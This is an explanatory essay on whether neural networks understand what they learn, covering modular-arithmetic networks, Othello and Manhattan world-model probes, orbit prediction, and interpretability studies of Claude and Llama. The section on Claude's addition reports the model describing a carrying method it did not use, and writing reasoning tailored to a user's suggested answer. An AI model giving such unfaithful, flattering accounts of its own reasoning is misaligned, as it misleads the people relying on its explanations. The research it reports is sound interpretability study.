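Long training does not guarantee that a network will learn a rule. Power and colleagues could not get a network to generalise on the operation *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* with a modulus of 97, even after training it on 95% of the table. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues compared many training methods on addition with a modulus of 31. All the networks fitted their training pairs, but only some went on to generalise.

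### The clock and the pizza

Two networks may both generalise but work differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add with a modulus of 59 and reported two methods that each reached perfect accuracy. One, which they called the Clock, is the method Nanda and colleagues had found. The other, the Pizza, also places numbers on a circle, but it takes the point halfway between the two numbers instead of adding their angles.

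A clock face shows why this works. On it, 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 5 and 8 all add up to 1. The midpoints between the numbers in each pair lie on one line through the centre, which runs from halfway between 12 and 1 to halfway between 6 and 7. Every sum has its own line, so a network can find the answer from the line that the midpoint lies on.

The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. A Pizza network should therefore be less confident the further apart its two numbers are on the circle, while a Clock network should not. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in a network with fixed attention, the step that sets how much a transformer takes from each input. When they cut the network down to one of its circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the failures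 occurred at particular distances between the numbers. With three circles it reached 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. A network with ordinary attention, which they classed as a Clock, still got everything right with three circles.

Many of Zhong and colleagues' networks fitted neither description. Only about a third of the one-layer networks and about a tenth of the deeper ones met the paper's strict standard for a circular arrangement of numbers. Some of the others placed the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks added.

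In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues question how different the Clock and the Pizza are. They took one network of each kind that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined whole groups of units instead of single ones. The hidden layers of both contained almost the same flat disc, the shape that halfway points produce. The researchers found the same result in hundreds of newly trained networks and concluded that the pure Clock does not arise naturally. But a network that received the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, formed a doughnut-shaped surface in its first layer, which keeps the two numbers separate. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the disc as a flattened version of the doughnut, and so as a member of the same family.

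McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe a method these networks share. Each unit responds to a group of possible answers, and the network combines several groups until one answer stands out. The researchers compare this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The network's groups are less exact than remainders, but a handful of them is enough to identify the answer.

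This evidence weakens the claim that the Clock and Pizza networks learned unrelated methods. Whether they use one method or two depends on how detailed a description must be to count as a method. Identical answers can still come from different processes, because a network that has memorised the training pairs gives the same answers on them as one that has learned the rule.

Networks can learn the same rule but use different numbers of units for it. Sager and colleagues trained networks with 256 units in the layer they studied. With the standard training method, the rule used the equivalent of about 154 units. Evening out the size of the corrections that training sent to each unit raised this to about 254. Both versions were at least 97% accurate on new pairs. The spread-out version withstood the loss of random units better, but the concentrated one learned subtraction about twice as fast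 when training continued.

### What the network understands

The network does best on accounts that treat understanding as compression or unification. A list of all 12,769 answers would take about 87,000 bits, but the rule needs only a formula and five frequencies. Beckmann and Queloz count this kind of change, from separate facts to a compact circuit that connects them, as principled understanding, the highest of their three grades. The network does more than Blockhead, but it unifies very little, because its rule covers a single table and the pairs held back for testing came from that same table.

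By Woodward's standard, the network's rule does well on changes to the two numbers, because increasing either one increases the total angle by the right amount. But the modulus is fixed in the weights rather than given as an input, so one step at frequency 14 is always 14/113 of a turn. Nanda and colleagues had to train new networks to study moduli of 53, 109 and 401. A pupil who had worked out the angle method could switch to modulus 109 by dividing the circle into 109 parts.

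The network has no input for the modulus, so it may seem unfair to fault it for ignoring the modulus. Adding that input would not be enough, though, because the network has learned nothing about how the angles should depend on the modulus. Subtraction is a fairer test, since it uses the same numbers and the same circle. Someone who grasps the method can subtract by turning the other way, but the networks that Sager and colleagues studied needed more training to subtract.

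The experience account, which holds that understanding requires contact with the thing understood, doesn't settle whether this network understands, because it is hard to say what the network would be in contact with. Power and colleagues point out that multiplication with a prime modulus, leaving out zero, is the same task for a network as addition with a modulus one smaller. With a modulus of 5, for instance, 2 × 4 makes 3. Renaming the symbols 1, 2, 4 and 3 as 0, 1, 2 and 3 turns this into 1 + 2 = 3 with a modulus of 4. The symbols alone don't distinguish the two operations, so a network that receives only symbols has learned the structure of a table rather than anything about numbers in particular.

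The network does worst on the abilities that Alison Hills requires for understanding. It can only output one of 113 symbols, so it can neither follow an explanation nor give one. Nanda and colleagues can state the rule, explain why five frequencies work better than one, and predict the effect of removing them. The network can do none of this, although it applies the rule more reliably than most people would. In that respect it resembles a pocket calculator, except that it learned its rule from examples.

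## Tests for an internal model of a game, a city and an orbit

Researchers could work out the clock-arithmetic network's whole method because the network was tiny and its task was a single table. With larger networks, they usually look for a world model, an internal representation of the state and rules of whatever the data are about. In a board game, the state is the position of the pieces, and the rules determine how each move changes it. A network trained only on lists of moves is never given the position. It might predict moves by learning which ones tend to follow which, or by working out the position after each move.

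The difference between understanding and mere competence should show when circumstances change. When a road closes, a map is more useful than a memorised route. Researchers have tested for world models using systems whose true state they can calculate, including the board game Othello, the streets of Manhattan and the orbits of planets.

### Reading a fact and showing that the network uses it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a fact from a network's internal activity. They record the activity many times, label each record with the fact (whether a certain square holds a black disc, for instance), train the probe on some records and test it on the rest. A linear probe only computes weighted sums of the activity. A nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network, so it can read facts encoded in more complicated ways, but it may also perform some of the computation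 that researchers then attribute to the network being studied.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Condensation on a kitchen window carries information about the temperature outside, even if the cook ignores it. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers also intervene on its activity, as they did with the clock-arithmetic network.

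Suppose the network's activity is two numbers, and a probe subtracts the second from the first. A positive result means the disc on a particular square is white, and a negative result means it is black. Activity of (1, 3) gives −2, or black. If a researcher adds (2, −2), the activity becomes (3, 1), which gives 2, or white. A network that uses this information should now output moves that are legal with a white disc on that square. If its moves stay the same, the probe has found information that the network doesn't use.

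### A board recovered from lists of moves

Othello players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly give the position.

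In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to continue lists of Othello moves. An arbitrary token represented each of the 60 squares where players can place a disc, so nothing in the input indicated that the squares formed a grid. They trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. On new games, the first copy's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

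To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that began with one of the four opening moves. This copy still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time. It had not memorised the lists of moves it was tested on. However, different lists can lead to the same position, so it may have seen some of the positions before.

A nonlinear probe then classified each square of the board as black, white or empty. At the best layer of the network trained on random games, it got 1.7% of squares wrong. On an untrained network the same kind of probe got about 26% wrong, and always guessing "empty" would get about 47% wrong.

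For the intervention, Li and colleagues altered the network's activity so that the probe read a single square differently. They did this for 1,000 positions that could occur in legal play and 1,000 that could not. Later layers partly corrected a change made to only one layer, so they repeated the change layer by layer. They then counted how many of the network's top choices were illegal on the altered board and how many legal moves it missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors for the possible positions and 0.06 for the impossible ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 without the intervention. The impossible positions are the better test, because the network can't have memorised moves for them.

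The first linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, which suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler one. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right for up to 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for colours. Working out the colour means combining "mine" or "yours" with whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do because it only computes a weighted sum. Recording discs as "mine" or "yours" suits the task because the rules are the same for both players.

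The right code also made the intervention simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a single vector to the activity at each layer, which cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc.

The network does not always need the whole board to find the legal moves. From about the middle of a game, it sometimes computed the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete position. Few squares are empty by then and more of them are legal moves, so a simpler method may be enough. But altering the network's internal board late in a game still changed its moves correctly, with 0.112 errors on average, so it probably uses more than one method.

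### A board computed by rules of thumb

The interventions show that the network uses an internal board, but not how it computes that board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, describes many rules of thumb in the network trained on random games, each covering a small part of the board. For example, when a player places a disc on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then have to correct the result. Some units respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which is useful because corners are rarely legal early in the game.

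The researchers also counted 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, and found 610 units that each detected some of these patterns almost perfectly. Their best guess was that the network has only a collection of independent rules, though they could not rule out that it also has a single compact algorithm.

Readers gave a good reply in comments published with the report. Updating the board one move at a time can take 60 steps in sequence, but the network has only eight layers, so it has to make many checks at once. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also becomes a long series of local checks when a computer runs it. The network's rules might amount to one algorithm carried out in parallel if a short description could generate them all. The report doesn't identify such a description or rule one out.

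How much it matters that the network uses hundreds of separate rules depends on the account of understanding. On Philip Kitcher's account, the rules count against the network because they unify little. On James Woodward's, it matters more that the network's moves change correctly when a disc changes, which they do.

### Two routes to the same corner

Choosing legal moves can be much easier than keeping track of a game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Vafa and colleagues therefore designed tests that use longer continuations.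 A toy map shows how these tests work. It has eight corners, with north at the top and two-way streets joining neighbouring corners.

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | D |
| E | F | G | H |

- **Same corner.** From A, "east, south" and "south, east" both lead to F, so a network with a coherent map must allow the same continuations after both. It fails if it accepts "east, east" after one route and rejects it after the other.
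- **Different corners.** F and G both allow north, east or west as the next turn, so a test of single turns cannot separate them. But a driver can go east twice from F and only once from G. A network fails if it accepts "east, east" from both.

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks trained on directions through Manhattan. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns. One network trained on shortest routes, another on routes that would be shortest in varying traffic, and a third on random walks.

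| Training routes | Legal next turns | Intersections a probe reads correctly | Score for treating the same corner alike | Continuations that separate two corners, correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest in varying traffic | Nearly 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The first network found the shortest route 97% of the time for pairs of starts and destinations it had not trained on. But it usually treated two routes to the same corner differently.

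That test is strict, however. The researchers drew 30 continuations for each pair of routes and failed the pair if the network gave any turn in any continuation a probability below 1%. If continuations failed independently, a network that handled 97.7% of them correctly would pass only half of the pairs. The researchers also generated the pairs by random walks, which are quite unlike the routes that two of the networks had trained on.

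### Impossible streets and detours

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by 6,400 of each network's routes. Their program used real streets where it could and added a false one only when a route was otherwise impossible. The map for the random-walk network had streets labelled north-west that faced east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. When the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network's errors were not just occasional slips in using a good map. Keyon Vafa told the Harvard Gazette that the network "just didn't really have any kind of conception of Manhattan".

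To test whether this mattered in practice, they replaced some of the networks' turns with random legal ones that still left a route to the destination. The table shows the share of the resulting routes that were valid.

| Turns replaced | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

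The first network was trained on shortest routes, which never contain a wrong turn, so every detour took it outside its training distribution. A driver with a map would still have found the way. The random-walk network was trained on routes that wander, which may be why it handled detours so much better.

Varied training seems to have helped in Othello too. Vafa and colleagues tested both of the networks that Li and colleagues had trained. The network trained on random games scored 98% for treating the same position alike, and at least 96% of its games stayed legal at every level of detours. The network trained on championship games scored 0%, and only 5% of its games stayed legal when 10% of its moves were replaced at random. The random games were also far more numerous, so we can't tell from this comparison whether variety or quantity mattered more.

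### A good map and a lost driver

A driver with a perfect map will also give impossible directions if he mistakes one corner for another, and his errors will not be random. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, argue that the random-walk network failed in this way. They found patterns for the intersections in its internal activity, and for 99.6% of intersections they could recognise the pattern with at least 90% accuracy.

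To look for streets, they inserted the pattern for one intersection, gave the network a turn, and measured which other pattern grew most. The pattern for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. They also changed the taxi's encoded position to an intersection beside the destination. The network's next turn was right for the new position in at least one trial for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. Requiring only one correct trial is a lenient standard, but the result is evidence that the network uses the map.

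The network also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a pattern that encodes the direction of the destination. When they set the compass to north or south, the taxi went that way. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

The patterns for thousands of intersections overlap because they share a small part of the network's activity. Normally the pattern for the taxi's actual position is the strongest. On rides unlike those in training, it weakens and the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, so the network may output a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's actual position. Intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns, so many of these mix-ups don't immediately produce an illegal turn.

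The routes used to draw the map made such mix-ups more likely because their destinations were typically 32 moves away, compared with 9 in training. Forced detours also took the taxi away from its destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the interference from other patterns, the probability of illegal turns fell by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

They also examined 146 pairs of routes from the same-corner test. The network encoded the correct shared intersection in every pair, including the 94 that failed. Longer continuations cut the score from 98% to 17%, although the network still almost always encoded the correct intersection. A low score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a network does not encode its location.

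These results count heavily against the claim that the random-walk network had no conception of Manhattan. In Noam Chomsky's terms, its competence was better than its performance. But Beckmann and colleagues confirm that the network is fragile. When they replaced three quarters of its turns with the legal turns to which it gave the lowest probability, it made an illegal turn of its own on 25.6% of rides. The network had also done best on the original tests, so finding a good map in it does not show that the networks trained on shortest routes have one.

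The disagreement is partly about what counts as a world model. Vafa and colleagues hold that a network has fully recovered one only if it can produce every valid sequence and no others. Beckmann and colleagues count a faithful map as a world model if it guides the network's choices, and they recommend studying how a network models its world instead of asking whether it has a world model.

Other researchers have tried to improve the networks. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a network to predict several turns ahead raised its same-corner score on the taxi data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used 48 layers, compared with 12 in the smaller original design, because extra depth helps transformers track a position.

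### From orbits to forces

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between each planet and the sun, *F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's force law.

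They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how closely predictions match the true values, and 1 is perfect.)

Their test examines a network's inductive bias, which is how it tends to fill the gaps when it learns something new from a few examples. On the toy map, a tester could give every corner a random colour, teach the network the colour for "east, south", then ask for the colour for "south, east". Both routes end at F, so a network that learns in terms of corners should give the same colour. For an orbit, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small data sets whose answers depended on this state, and trained a copy of the network on each. The copies often gave similar answers for very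 different states, and different answers for similar ones.

They then had the network predict forces directly. Given 1% of the true forces on the planets of our solar system, it predicted the rest badly. A simple method that was given the true state, and based each prediction on the two most similar examples, did well with the same data, so the examples were sufficient.

In a larger test, the researchers trained the network on the strength of the force in thousands of systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. For one sample of solar systems, the best formula was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × *m*₁)), which makes no physical sense and doesn't include distance. Four other samples each gave a different wrong formula. When given answers based on the true state, the same program found Newton's law every time.

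A planet's path reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, which the formula requires, so Vafa and colleagues gave the network two known forces from each test orbit. The network then only had to work out the effect of distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which noticeably move each other, and that network's formula was wrong too.

### When prediction favours Kepler

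*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to the way the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin an arbitrary token, so the network had to learn that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. It learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read the coordinates from the network's representations of the tokens, R² was only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters. A network that represents positions this poorly can't accurately calculate distances, or the forces that depend on them.

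Liu and colleagues trained new networks on plain coordinates and added noise to the training inputs, which made the networks more robust to their own small errors. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they received. With 100 positions, probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the forces with only about 0.9. With two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the forces and 0.9 for the ellipse.

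The arithmetic of motion helps to explain this. Over a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

If a planet moves from 10 to 12 along one axis in one time step, it will reach 14 in the next unless something pulls on it. If it reaches only 13.5, the pull accounts for the missing 0.5. A network given only two positions sees too little of the orbit to extend the curve, so it needs to calculate the pull, as in Newton's method. With 100 positions, a network can use Kepler's method, fitting an ellipse and following it. The networks given more positions also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Training on prediction alone can therefore favour Kepler's method over Newton's.

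The reply shows that a transformer can learn to represent forces, but on an easier problem. Liu and colleagues gave every sun the same mass, so the force per unit of the planet's mass depended only on where the planet was. In the original data the suns' masses varied tenfold, and two positions are not enough to reveal a sun's mass. Restricting the network to two positions also gives it a strong hint from people who already know Newton's laws. Liu and colleagues relied on probes and did not intervene on the network to confirm that it uses the forces they found.

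### The networks compared

| Network | New cases it handled | Where it broke down | What researchers found inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | New games, an omitted opening, detours | Rare illegal moves | A board that its moves depend on |
| Othello, championship games | Most moves in new games | Games with a few detours | A less accurate board |
| Taxis, shortest routes | New starts and destinations | Rides with a few detours | The current intersection, in most cases |
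| Taxis, random walks | New starts and destinations, many detours | Long rides far from the destination | A map it uses, and a position it sometimes loses |
| Orbits, positions in bins | New solar systems | Predicting forces | A rough record of positions |

The networks generalised well to new examples of the task they were trained on. Most failures came when researchers changed the task or tested them in situations that were rare in training.

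A network's representations also seem to depend on what it is trained to do. Vafa and colleagues trained other Othello networks further to output the whole board. These networks often got some discs wrong, but the boards they produced frequently had the same legal moves as the true boards, so they had recovered "enough of" the board to predict moves. The taxi network likewise produces similar patterns for intersections with the same legal turns. These results are compatible with the accurate boards that Nanda and colleagues found, because a probe can extract information that a network does not use when it learns a new task from a few examples. The networks also differed in design.

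All of these networks are small by present standards, and each was trained on a single subject. A network trained only on orbits gains nothing from a law that also covers falling objects, so its failure is weak evidence about a language model that has also processed physics textbooks. The success with Othello is equally hard to extend to language models, because 20 million random games cover the rules of Othello far more thoroughly than any collection of text covers the world.

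Vafa and colleagues tried their 2024 tests on language models, using puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seating plans, it gave consistent answers only 21% of the time about which further clues were possible. This result is for a 2023 model. It also comes from the model's answers alone, so it can't show whether GPT-4 lacked a coherent representation of the seats or had one and failed to use it.

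## What has been found inside large language models

Probes work well for Othello or a city map because the researcher knows in advance which facts to look for. A language model deals with nearly everything people write about, so researchers first need a way to discover what it represents.

### Finding features

Most units in a network respond to a mixture of unrelated things. This is probably because a model represents far more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units that it also uses for other concepts.

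Suppose a model represents three concepts with two units. "Bridge" sets the units to (1, 0), "poem" to (−0.5, 0.87) and "tax" to (−0.5, −0.87). To measure how active a concept is, a later layer multiplies the units' values by that concept's two numbers and adds the products. If the values are (1, 0), the result is 1 for "bridge" and −0.5 for the other two, so the layer can pick out "bridge" by ignoring negative results. The first unit alone is ambiguous, because −0.5 could mean "poem" or "tax". The scheme works only while few concepts are active at once. When all three are active, the values cancel out to (0, 0).

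Researchers call such a direction a feature. To find features, they train a second network to reproduce the model's activity using a very large number of units, only a few of which can be active at a time. Many of these units respond to one recognisable thing, which researchers identify by looking at the texts that activate each unit.

In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found millions of features in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. As Beckmann and Queloz recount, this feature responded to mentions of the bridge in different languages, indirect descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", and images. Only this bridge produced its strongest activity, so it was not a feature for bridges or landmarks in general.

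The researchers then fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, and Claude steered every conversation towards the bridge. When someone asked about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, instead of saying that it had none. The feature can therefore drive what the model writes. But ten times the maximum is far outside normal operation, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much Claude relies on the feature in ordinary conversation.

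### Tracing the steps to an answer

To explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, we need to know how its features affect one another as well as what they are. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced these effects in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They built a replacement for parts of the model out of 30 million features, then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. The replacement only approximates the model, so they treated each diagram of these contributions as a hypothesis and tested it by intervening on Claude itself.

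One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram contained two routes to "Austin". One linked Dallas directly to Austin, since the two cities often appear together, and the other first identified the state as Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, Claude answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step affected the answer.

Another prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude's most likely answer was visual disturbances. The prompt never mentioned pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active and activated features for its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Claude suggested asking about loss of appetite, which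 fits a bile duct problem instead. This evidence comes from a single textbook case.

Claude also planned rhymes in advance when it wrote verse. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the next line, and altering these features changed how that line ended. A model that produces one token at a time can therefore prepare for a word several tokens away. The researchers found such planning in only about half of the poems they examined.

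Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. Even those examples cover only a small part of what the model does. They show that such steps can occur in a language model, but not how common they are.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Arithmetic is a good subject for this method because people know exactly what a correct procedure looks like. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, two sets of features work in parallel:

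- One path estimates the size of the answer. Its features represent something near 36 plus something near 60, and lead to a feature for sums near 92.
- The other path uses only the last digits. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5.
- Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The estimate is 3 too low, but this doesn't change the answer, because the next candidate, 85, is 7 away from the estimate. Neither path could produce the answer alone. The last-digit path relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, as most people do when they add.

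Claude uses the same features outside arithmetic questions. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes had to end at minute 45. It was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so adding 1959 to the volume number gives the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, Claude's predicted year changed to 1998. The method generalises across very different texts, since memorised sums would not explain how Claude finds the year of a journal.

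### A correct explanation of a different method

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude how it had got 95. It said that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The diagram for the answer 95 showed the same two paths as before and no carrying.

Claude correctly explained why 36 plus 59 is 95, but gave a false account of how it had found the answer. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but learned to add by whatever method reduced its error, and nothing in training required the explanation to match the method.

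Claude's explanation is evidence of comprehension if comprehension means grasping why the answer is right, though Claude could have been reciting a familiar paragraph. If comprehension also includes access to one's own reasons, Claude lacked it here. An estimate and a last digit together determine a sum for a good reason, but Claude gave no sign of having that reason in mind, so in this exchange it was what Dennett called a free-floating reason.

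People often lack this access too, for instance when a forgotten word comes back to them. But a person who has just added two numbers on paper can usually describe the steps correctly, because she followed them on purpose. Her description also helps someone else predict her mistakes. A pupil who adds by columns may forget to carry and get 85 for 36 + 59, but can't make that mistake with 31 + 42, where there is nothing to carry. A system that combines an estimate with a last digit could still be off by ten on the second sum. If it estimated 67, it would answer 63 instead of 73, because 63 is the closest number ending in 3. Someone who relied on Claude's explanation would not expect a mistake in that sum.

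A false account is more worrying when the model has no good method. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a calculation that multiplies the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had got 4 by hand. Claude can't work out that cosine without tools. It gave the cosine as 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5, so its result matched the suggested answer. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the written reasoning changed to match it. On an easier problem that needed the square root of 0.64, Claude did the calculation it described, even when given a wrong suggestion. A model's written reasoning is therefore only sometimes a true record of how it reached its answer, and a reader may be unable to tell when.

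### Rules of thumb and a shared calculator

Like Claude, Meta's Llama 3 adds in an unexpected way. Nikankin and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that it does arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". As Queloz and Beckmann summarise the finding, each rule of thumb becomes active only when the numbers fall within a certain range. On this account, the model has no single procedure for all sums and should fail where its rules are missing or disagree.

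A 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues, which Queloz and Beckmann also describe, found a more general mechanism in a closely related model, Llama 3.1 8B. A group of 28 units in one layer did the adding for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, the model converts June to 6 and adds 8 to get 14. Later layers turn 14 into 2, for February.

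The model does this addition with circles, like the small network that learned clock arithmetic, but its circles repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers. The numbers 4, 9, 14 and 19 share one position on the circle of 5 but have separate positions on the circle of 20. The model used this decimal method for everything, including months and weekdays. Feucht and colleagues had expected a circle of 12 for months and a circle of 7 for weekdays, since these would make the answers wrap round automatically.

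The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A number's position on the circle of 10 is its last digit, and its position on the circle of 100 gives its rough size, so a set of circles narrows down an answer much as Claude's two paths do. Whether researchers call the result one algorithm or a collection of partial rules depends partly on how much detail they include, as it did with the rules found in the Othello network. On Philip Kitcher's account, what matters is how much one procedure covers. By that standard, Llama's adder is better than the clock-arithmetic network because Llama uses it for several kinds of question, while the other network's modulus was fixed in its weights.

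### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz sort findings like these into three levels. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected.

Conceptual understanding is the lowest level. A model has it when a feature connects the many ways one thing can appear, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. The second level, understanding of the state of the world, consists of links between features that correspond to facts. When Llama or Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays", the feature for Jordan activates the feature for basketball. This level also includes tracking changes, as the Othello network does with its board. The highest level is principled understanding, which the clock-arithmetic network reached when a compact circuit replaced its memorised answers.

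The levels are useful because they allow different verdicts on different parts of one model. Claude's step from Dallas to Texas involves concepts and a fact, but no principle. Beckmann and Queloz don't assume that higher levels replace lower ones, and accept that models also memorise passages and rely on shallow word statistics.

It is harder to decide when a link between features counts as knowledge of a fact. Features for Dallas could activate features for Texas because the city is in that state, or features for oil because texts often mention the two together. Only the first link by itself answers a question about where Dallas is. A link counts as knowledge of a fact only if it leads to the right answer for the relation in question. Researchers can test this by changing one concept and asking several questions about it.

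The account also treats understanding as a matter of internal organisation, so it suits philosophers who define understanding as unification or compression better than those who require the ability to give one's reasons. Claude's method of addition, for example, could count as well organised even though Claude describes it incorrectly.

### Many mechanisms and one answer

In their 2026 paper, Queloz and Beckmann compare a language model to a jury whose members change every day. Each day's panel corresponds to a layer of the model. It reads the notes that earlier panels left and adds its own. The notes correspond to features that later layers can use. Some jurors are experts, while others judge witnesses by their manner. Nobody is in charge, but the jury has to deliver one verdict on the last day.

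They claim that a model's outputs generally come from many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality. These mechanisms can combine, as in Claude's addition, or replace one another. When GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has to name the person John gave a drink to, some parts of it copy the name "Mary" from earlier in the sentence. If researchers switch off one of these parts, others in later layers take over. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports twenty searches of GPT-2 for a small set of connections that could do a given task alone. The searches found several such sets, with little overlap between them.

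One mechanism in a model can also override another. Queloz and Beckmann describe a circuit that correctly determines whether an argument is valid from its form alone. When the premises are absurd, such as "all vegetation is an institution", other mechanisms that respond to the content can outweigh it. In another case, models failed to balance brackets because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%, so the models already contained a good method.

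A failure therefore has several possible explanations. The model may have no good method. It may have a good method that the question did not activate, or that received a wrong input, as when the taxi network lost track of its position. Other mechanisms may have outweighed the good method, or the model may have had to answer before it could finish the computation. A success can also have more than one explanation. Researchers trained GPT-2 to judge whether film reviews were favourable, and it did so reliably, but partly by recognising actors' names. When they replaced an actor's name with one that usually appeared in reviews of the opposite kind, the model's judgement often changed.

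A model may use separate mechanisms to explain a concept and to apply it, so it can succeed at one and fail at the other. GPT-4o, for example, defined a rhyme scheme and then broke it. Queloz and Beckmann don't take this as proof that the understanding was fake, since the knowledge of rhyme was evidently somewhere in the model.

One objection is that the human brain also does many things at once. Queloz and Beckmann agree that it does, but reply that people have learned to coordinate their abilities, helped by pen and paper and by having to explain themselves to others. Models may be able to do something similar. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a simple program to choose whether a basic model should next plan, check or go back, and to adjust the model's activity to match. This closed most of the gap between the basic model and one trained to reason at length.

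Queloz and Beckmann replace a single verdict on a model's understanding with two separate judgements, one of its depth, meaning how accurate and general the model's good mechanisms are, and one of how strongly those mechanisms control what it does. For instance, the worked examples that improved GPT-4's addition in base 9 probably gave a method it already had more control over its answers.

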